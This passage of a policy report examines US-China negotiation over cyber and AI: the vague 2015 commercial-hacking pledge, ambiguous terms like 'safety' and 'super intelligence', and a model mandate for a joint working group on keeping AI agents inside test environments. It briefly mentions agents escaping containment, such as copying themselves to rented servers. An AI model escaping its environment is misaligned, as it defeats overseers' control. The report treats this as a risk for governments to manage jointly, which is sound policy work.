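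The fact sheet contained two kinds of promise, one of which was procedural. Each government would give timely responses to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, investigate within the limits of its own laws and report back, according to the excerpt in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. A high-level dialogue would meet twice a year to review the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Officials could check this promise by counting requests and replies.

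The other, more famous promise was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Almost every phrase gave an accused government a possible defense. Jones Day's *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge* (2015) found the announcement short on details.

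| Words in the promise | A possible defence |
|---|---|
| "knowingly support" | The hackers were contractors, or officers earning money on the side, and we didn't know |
| "intellectual property" | We took personnel files, which the promise doesn't cover |
| "with the intent" | We wanted the designs for our armed forces |
| "to companies or commercial sectors" | No company ever received the files |

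American negotiators wanted the intent clause so that only spying for a particular company would be forbidden. The US government regards such spying as wrong but considers spying for national security normal. Few other countries recognise the distinction, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016).

The distinction is also hard to apply to real thefts. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that tracked Chinese hackers, describes a group that collected data about navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. Such software is useful to both an air force and an exporter, and FireEye wrote that it could hardly classify such a theft without seeing what the thieves did with the data. In an earlier case, American prosecutors said Chinese officers had stolen files from a solar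 panel maker, but any of about 400 Chinese exporters could have benefited. A victim could therefore prove that a theft had happened without being able to show that it breached the agreement.

#### What happened to the intrusions

Soon after the agreement, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise and that breaches by groups based there had fallen by 90% in two years. The figure came from FireEye, which had counted 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups since early 2013, including 182 on American networks. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA also said they were seeing less Chinese hacking.

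FireEye gave the agreement little credit because the decline had begun in mid-2014. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, also warned that FireEye's data did not prove the deal was working. Press accounts of FireEye's monthly chart show the timing in more detail. Some of the numbers below come from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

| Month | Intrusions | Reported by |
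|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | Dark Reading |
| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Dark Reading |

If both outlets read the chart correctly, the number fell by about 30 in the 15 months to July 2015, by another 30 in the few weeks before Xi's visit, and only slightly more after the agreement. In the weeks before the visit, the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and both governments were preparing the summit. FireEye thought the drop in those weeks might have been intended to avoid bad publicity. The timing suggests that diplomacy may still have helped, but more through the threat of sanctions and the wish for a smooth summit than through the text of the agreement.

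There are several other explanations for the longer decline:

- **Military reform.** Xi was centralising the army's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. James Lewis, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought China was keeping the agreement for this reason and not because it had made a promise.
- **Exposure and punishment.** Security companies had published detailed accounts of Chinese operations, and in May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking.
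- **Quieter methods.** Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute suggested that hackers had stopped sucking up everything and begun to choose their targets, which would make them harder to notice.

The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Quieter methods remain a possible explanation, since FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw. It found no coordinated change in tactics among the groups still active, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because the quietest groups would be missing from the data. Military reform and American pressure fit the mid-2014 turning point better, and they could easily have worked together, because a public indictment gives a leader a good reason to discipline officers he already distrusts.

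Hacking of companies continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, although in several cases it saw no data leave. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative's office reported that Chinese cyber theft was continuing. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with stealing technology and business secrets for China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said this broke the 2015 promise. The Chinese government denied it. The text included no way for the two sides to decide who was right.

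The agreement had some value. Daniel McWhorter of FireEye thought China could accept it because its policy had already changed, and the same was true of the nuclear promise in Lima. But whether a government had kept the cyber clause depended on its private purpose, whereas the Lima sentence requires no judgment about motives. The cyber text was no help when China's reasons for restraint weakened.

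### "Secure and controllable", "safety" and "super intelligence"

Terms of reference should therefore use words that both sides can apply to the same case, using evidence both can obtain. Three phrases in the current talks do not meet this standard.

| Phrase | One reading | Another reading | Something people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Secure and controllable" | Users can trust the system | China doesn't depend on foreign technology | An operator can shut the system down within five minutes |
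| "AI safety" | The model does no accidental harm | The state is secure against attack and unwelcome content | The model doesn't help untrained people plan a chemical attack |
| "Super intelligence" | All AI, including today's | A future system far beyond any human | General-purpose models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power |

Translation makes the term "safety" more ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so even if both delegations are honest, a Chinese official can accept an English text about AI safety whose Chinese version also covers censorship and foreign threats.

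Even Americans use "super intelligence" (SI) in different senses. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people, and a member of Congress shared it and called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, as VOA reported. As the Trump administration uses the term, such a ban would cover the chatbots on people's phones. Similarly, a promise to test every SI system before release would cover even a spam filter under the administration's definition, but no existing system under the technical one.

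The word "control" also needs to be used carefully. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, by which he meant regulation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The two statements are compatible only because they use the word in different senses.

Drafters could find these problems before the leaders sign anything by writing five short cases, such as an agent that copies itself to a rented server, and asking each delegation separately whether the proposed text covers them. If the answers differ, the text isn't ready. This is quicker than negotiating a definition, and it would have exposed the problem with the intent clause within an hour.

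### How outside experts get a say

Much of the relevant knowledge is outside government. Kimmel writes that both governments are only beginning to form positions and recruit people who can work with AI companies on policy. Officials can draw on outsiders in at least four ways, each with a different weakness.

**Track 2 meetings** are good for trying out wording. Brookings and Tsinghua University held theirs quietly, partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in discussing military AI themselves. Their side-by-side glossary could go straight into an official group's papers. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. With so many, officials may struggle to tell which conclusions have support in Beijing and which are one professor's opinion. An official who sits in as an observer can judge this better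 than one who reads the report.

**Company engineers** know the most about how models fail, but their employers have money at stake. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, although Nvidia sells the chips in dispute between the two governments. Engineers are most useful as witnesses who explain how an agent escaped, take questions and leave before the officials discuss what to do. A lawyer should review their slides beforehand, since competitors will see them.

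**Testing institutes** can supply permanent members, because their staff understand the models and don't sell them. Camp and Bachman want more technical specialists in Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings and a leading role for American national laboratories, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center. They wrote this for Sandia, which has an interest in the recommendation. Sandia has relevant experience, but it works for the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, and Chinese engineers may need special permission to meet its staff.

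A public call for comments lets officials hear from people they don't know. After the May summit, the US government issued a call about the Board of Trade that covered matters as specific as tariff changes on non-sensitive products. Kimmel proposes a similar call on AI, in which the government would ask, among other things, what early signs of danger people see in the latest open-weight models and which industry practices the two governments could jointly endorse.

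A public call for comments is easy to issue, but companies with lobbyists respond more often than academics, and chip makers would use it to argue about export controls. Chinese officials would also read the published replies. The notice should contain a few precise questions and let people submit sensitive answers in confidence.

### Terms of reference for one group

The draft below applies these lessons to one topic, how to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. It is an invented example, and neither government has proposed it.

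*Illustration: draft terms of reference*

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| **Task** | The group compares how developers keep autonomous software agents inside a test environment, and how they stop an agent that gets out. |
| **Key definition** | An agent has left its test environment when it connects to a computer that is not on the written list for that test. |
| **Exclusions** | The group does not discuss export controls, access to models, weapons, intelligence operations, unrepaired software flaws or compensation for past incidents. |
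| **Chairs** | Each side appoints one official below ministerial rank, who reports to the head of its delegation to the economic consultations. |
| **Members** | Each side sends six people: the chair, a diplomat, an AI regulator or standards official, two engineers who test models and one specialist in responding to cyber incidents. |
| **Outside experts** | Each side may invite up to three company engineers to an opening session. They do not attend the rest of the meeting. |
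| **First-year products** | The group produces a glossary of five terms in both languages, a comparison of each side's containment checks, and the results of one parallel exercise. |
| **Calendar** | The group meets in March, June, September and December 2027, twice in person and twice by video. The two sides publish the date, participants and subjects within three days. |
| **Review** | The mandate ends on 1 March 2028 unless both sides renew it. |

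Containing AI agents does well on the usual criteria for choosing a topic. An agent that escapes can damage either country, methods of isolating a computer reveal little about how capable a model is, and neither side gives up a lead by containing its agents. Loss of control is also on both Bessent's and Cai Cuihong's lists of topics. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American companies, which could make the first meeting uncomfortable for the Americans but might also make Chinese officials more willing to come.

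The phrase "autonomous software agents" avoids the choice between AI and SI and lets each government keep its own name for the wider dialogue. The definition doesn't depend on motives, so engineers can apply it by comparing a connection log with a list. One gap is that an agent that sends a harmful email through a permitted mail server doesn't count as having left its environment, though many engineers would say it had. In the first year, getting the same answer from American and Chinese engineers matters more than covering every case.

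Most of the exclusions keep out subjects that are better handled elsewhere or have no chance of agreement. Compensation is excluded because company lawyers would otherwise stop their engineers from speaking frankly. Without weapons on the agenda, the group needs no military officers, so it is easier to convene when military contacts are frozen. But defence ministries won't hear the discussion directly, so the chairs should send the glossary to the two militaries' working group on crisis communication.

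Two engineers on each side are enough to check each other's claims, and a delegation of six can sit at one table. The American engineers could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Chinese engineers from CAICT. The chairs report to Bessent and He but meet on their own dates, so a difficult tariff round needn't take up time set aside for AI.

The products get harder through the year. Five terms is a reasonable target, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on their first six only at their ninth meeting. "Contained" should be one of the five, because the two sides will need it for the incident channel. For the comparison, each side would bring a checklist that its developers already use, and the other would criticise it. This follows the CNAS advice to share existing standards before writing new ones.

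In the exercise, both teams would run the same downloadable model as an agent on a harmless task, such as sorting files, inside a closed network with three deliberate security gaps. Each team would report how many minutes it took to notice the agent using a gap and how many more to stop it. The teams could then work out why one was faster. They would learn something about each other's monitoring but nothing about either country's secret models.

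Fixed dates and short public notices would make a missed meeting visible. At the review date, both governments must decide whether the group is worth keeping, and they can judge it by its products. If the glossary and the comparison exist but the exercise failed, they might renew the group for another year. If only the glossary exists, they should probably close the group and move its engineers to the incident channel. Because the group ends automatically unless renewed, a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan in February 2028 could end it without anyone choosing to. The chairs could guard against this by deciding on renewal at the December meeting, nearly three months before the deadline.

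## What keeps narrow talks going and what ends them

A government can cancel the next meeting even if the group's mandate is well drafted, and the reason is often a dispute unrelated to the group's task. **Linkage** means making progress on one issue depend on another, or suspending talks over an unrelated dispute. The United States, China and Russia have all used it.

The table compares six older cases, two between Washington and Moscow and four between Washington and Beijing. Each ran into at least one serious dispute.

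| Case | Scope | Lead body | Frequency | Shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 (Soviet Union) | How ships and aircraft behave when they meet | The two navies | Yearly review | Afghanistan, 1979; Korean airliner, 1983 | Reviews continued through the Cold War |
| Maritime consultations, 1998 (China) | Safety at sea and in the air | The two militaries | Yearly in principle | Belgrade, 1999; Taiwan, 2022 | Broken off several times, but resumed |
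| Cyber working group, 2013 (China) | Hacking and conduct in cyberspace | Foreign ministries | No settled rhythm | American charges against Chinese officers, 2014 | Never revived, but replaced in 2015 |
| Talks China cut off in 2022 | Military contacts, crime, drugs, migration, climate | Several ministries | Varied | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Most resumed by late 2024 |
| Strategic stability working groups, 2021 (Russia) | Future arms control; weapons and actions with strategic effects | Foreign ministries | None settled | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Stopped by Washington |
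| Counternarcotics working group, 2024 (China) | Fentanyl and the chemicals used to make it | White House and China's public security ministry | Senior meetings and expert contacts | American tariffs, 2025 | Cooperation continued |

### Two agreements about safety at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other by flying low over the other side's ships and steering across their paths. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row. The American navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during a summit between the two countries' leaders. It forbids mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires each navy to give several days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping.

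The agreement also requires an annual review, at which naval officers went through the past year's incidents and argued about who had broken which rule. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a quarrel that followed the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the meeting but did not end the series. The officers had a practical reason to keep coming, since their own crews would be at risk in another collision. They also kept the meetings quiet, so neither government could gain much politically by cancelling one.

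In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed an agreement with a similar purpose, but it set up only annual consultations on maritime safety. The two ministries did not add rules of conduct until 2014. China pulled back from military contacts after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999. The two sides used the consultations to discuss the April 2001 collision near Hainan involving an American surveillance plane, but not until September. The Americans wanted to talk about flying safely, while the Chinese wanted the surveillance flights to stop. China cancelled the consultations again in August 2022, and they resumed in April 2024.

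The American-Soviet agreement and the 1998 American-Chinese agreement both covered maritime safety, relied on military officers and provided for yearly meetings, so these features cannot explain why the Soviet channel was steadier. The most likely explanation is that Moscow and Washington shared the risk more evenly. American and Soviet ships followed each other around the world, and either navy could lose a crew. In 1998 most American-Chinese encounters took place near China, where Beijing had little interest in making American patrols safer. Its reluctance should weaken as the Chinese navy sails further from home.

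### Two groups that never recovered

The American-Chinese cyber working group first met in July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden began revealing American surveillance. The Chinese foreign ministry suspended the group in May 2014, immediately after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking. The Americans wanted the group to discuss Chinese hacking, and the criminal case made that very awkward for Chinese diplomats.

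In December 2015 the two governments returned to the subject without reviving the group, opening the cybercrime dialogue they had promised alongside their agreement on commercial hacking. Law enforcement and security officials led it, and they had requests for evidence to send each other.

The American-Russian groups had even less time. On 30 September 2021, officials in the strategic stability dialogue agreed to create one working group on the principles and objectives of future arms control and another on capabilities and actions with strategic effects. Russia invaded Ukraine less than five months later, and the Biden administration stopped the dialogue. Hardly anyone depended on the groups by then, though even an established group would have struggled to survive a war of that size. The two governments did not agree on a successor until the three-way nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen.

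### What China cut off in 2022, and how the drug talks came back

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China responded by suspending military, law enforcement and climate talks, as Kimmel recounts. The foreign ministry listed three cancelled military channels, including the maritime consultations, and five suspended areas of cooperation: illegal migration, criminal legal assistance, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

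China mostly suspended talks that the Americans wanted more than it did, at least in the short run, and did not suspend talks on trade. American commanders wanted military contacts to prevent accidents, climate was one of Biden's priorities, and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid often made with Chinese chemicals, was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Biden and Xi agreed to reopen the climate talks in November 2022, and most of the other channels returned after they met at Woodside a year later.

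The drug talks resumed as a working group, which first met in Beijing in January 2024. In return, Washington had to lift trade restrictions on a forensic institute run by China's public security ministry. That September, China imposed controls on three fentanyl ingredients, which gave both sides a result to cite from the cooperation.

In early 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and gave fentanyl as the reason. China retaliated and told the Americans to deal with their own drug problem, but it now had a strong incentive to keep cooperating, because that might get the tariffs removed. That November Washington cut them from 20% to 10% in return for Chinese promises on the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

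The United States was still making requests about fentanyl ingredients in September 2026, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, according to Xinhua's longer Chinese text, Xi called the two countries' work against drugs effective and Trump cited results on fentanyl. Neither man mentioned the working group in that account, so their praise is better evidence about the cooperation than about the group.

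### What helped, and how far the comparison goes

Channels seem to do better when the participants need them for their daily work. Naval officers and police had incidents to explain and requests to send, while the diplomats in the cyber group mainly had each other's accusations to deal with. But officers can't overrule their leaders, as the maritime consultations show.

Fixed dates probably do more to help a channel recover than to prevent a suspension. After each break, the American and Chinese militaries already had an annual meeting to return to, while the cyber group had no such routine.

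Low publicity and leaders' backing both help, but they can conflict. The Soviet-American naval talks benefited from being dull, while American-Chinese channels usually resumed only after the two presidents had met. Kimmel thinks signals from leaders give officials "top-cover" for practical work. But leaders want to announce what they have backed, and announcing a channel makes it a better target. The 1972 agreement avoided this problem by starting with a summit and leaving the later talks to naval officers.

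The drug talks also complicate the usual advice to protect working groups from linkage. Washington's tariffs put pressure on the cooperation but also made it more valuable to China. Linkage can keep a channel open if each side gets something it wants from the bargain, but the arrangement is fragile because either side may decide it isn't getting enough.

Six cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered, and they aren't independent. China's decision in 2022 interrupted the maritime consultations and ended the earlier drug cooperation, so three rows of the table share a single event. The counternarcotics group is less than three years old and hasn't faced a new Taiwan crisis.

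The surviving channels may also have had easier subjects, since a navy loses when ships collide but an intelligence agency gains when a hack succeeds. If that is why the naval talks lasted, copying their meeting schedule won't help much in talks about AI-enabled hacking. The comparison is also biased towards famous breakdowns, because histories rarely record channels that quietly stop meeting.

### Why governments want to be able to walk out

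Governments have reasons not to rule out suspending talks about shared dangers. A diplomatic protest requires no sacrifice, so the other side may ignore it. Sanctions and military moves are harder to ignore, but they can start a fight. Suspending talks falls between these options. The government that does it gives up something of value, which makes its anger more believable, and it can reverse the decision in a day. The United States has done this too, stopping its strategic stability dialogue with Russia in 2022 and postponing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing in February 2023 over the Chinese balloon.

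If a government could never suspend a channel, it might choose something harsher in a crisis or refuse to open the channel at all. But suspending talks does not always replace harsher measures. In August 2022, China suspended the talks and also held large military exercises around Taiwan.

Suspending talks also becomes a weaker signal the more often a government does it, because its rival learns little about how serious the latest dispute is. And if the rival makes a concession to restart the talks, as Washington did with the forensic institute, it gives that government a reason to suspend them again.

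The side that wants the talks more is therefore in a weak position. According to The Straits Times, Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip. Such statements help build support for the dialogue in Washington, but Beijing also learns from them what it could take away.

A partial solution is to give governments something they can suspend at little risk. The two sides could agree to continue incident alerts even if either suspends the wider AI dialogue, just as Russia kept sending missile-launch notices after it suspended its participation in New START. China could then cancel a meeting with Bessent in protest over Taiwan without cutting off the duty officer who needs to know that an AI agent is inside a hospital network. Nothing could force that officer's superiors to let him answer, but they would have less to gain from silence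 because cancelling the meeting would already have registered their protest.

### Twenty-eight months without official AI talks

The AI talks stopped without anyone suspending them. After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, officials held no acknowledged conversation about AI until September 2026, apart from whatever they said to agree on the nuclear sentence for Lima. By contrast, China cancelled the maritime consultations outright, and they resumed after 20 months.

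| Period | Approximate length | State of relations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 8 months | No second round; Lima statement; American election |
| January to October 2025 | 9 months | New American president; trade war |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 7 months | Trade truce, but still no AI talks |
| May to September 2026 | 4 months | Leaders had agreed to talk; officials had not met |

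The trade war, the obvious explanation, covers only about a third of the gap. Chip controls caused trouble throughout. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But by then, more than six months had passed since Geneva without a second meeting.

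The change of president also mattered. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration was wary of anything that looked like a safety rule. A standing group with a scheduled meeting would have forced the new officials to decide whether to keep it. Because the Geneva talks had not created one, the officials could let the talks lapse without making a decision.

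The trade truce in the autumn of 2025 removed one obstacle but did not restart the talks. Alarm over what Anthropic's Mythos could do, and then a summit, brought them back. The lack of a standing body seems to be the cause that persisted throughout the period, though this is partly a guess, because neither government has explained why it let the talks lapse.

### The strains of November 2026

The revived dialogue ran into two disputes in its second month after the Washington summit. The first was about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. In early November The New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Guo Jiakun called the spying allegation "groundless" and a "smear", according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation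 linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and Huang resigned within days.

Both governments kept the affair out of the dialogue. Bessent did not mention it in his New York speech on 10 November, The Straits Times reported. After the Shenzhen meeting, he and Trump both said it had not come up, according to Mint.

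The second dispute, over the Commerce Department's chip rule of 16 November, was harder to avoid. The rule requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, thought the Huang controversy had driven the decision, which would make the two disputes parts of the same shock to the dialogue.

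The rule could seriously damage Chinese AI companies. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The new restrictions threaten both sources, though their effect depends a lot on enforcement.

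Mint reported that Bessent's department had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, so he was in charge of the AI dialogue and also partly responsible for the measure most likely to disrupt it. This may help, because he can explain the rule to He Lifeng directly and knows how much room there is to adjust it. But his dual role also makes it harder to persuade Chinese officials that safety talks and chip controls are separate.

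Beijing reacted angrily but did not walk out. Guo called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation in the same statement, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Neither reported statement threatened the AI dialogue. Two days later in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that differences they couldn't settle at once should be managed constructively and that their teams needed to keep communicating.

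On 24 November, the day after Trump helped Huang get his job back, China extended its pause on the minerals ban until 27 January. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute from spilling over into the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". Beijing could therefore still link minerals to chips later. Xi also had reasons to be patient, including a party leadership congress in 2027 and another meeting with Trump due in December.

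Neither side therefore suspended the dialogue in November. The chip rule may have delayed the missing working-level round, but the maritime and agricultural working groups met after the rule came out, so there was no general freeze. Chinese officials may have singled out the only group on AI, though nothing they have published shows this.

More disputes are likely in the new year. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and an American investigation into Chinese overcapacity could lead to new tariffs. William Yang of the International Crisis Group also expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

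If the truce collapses, tariffs will probably crowd AI out of the economic consultations. Officials who want a separate date for the AI talks would do best to set it before 10 January.
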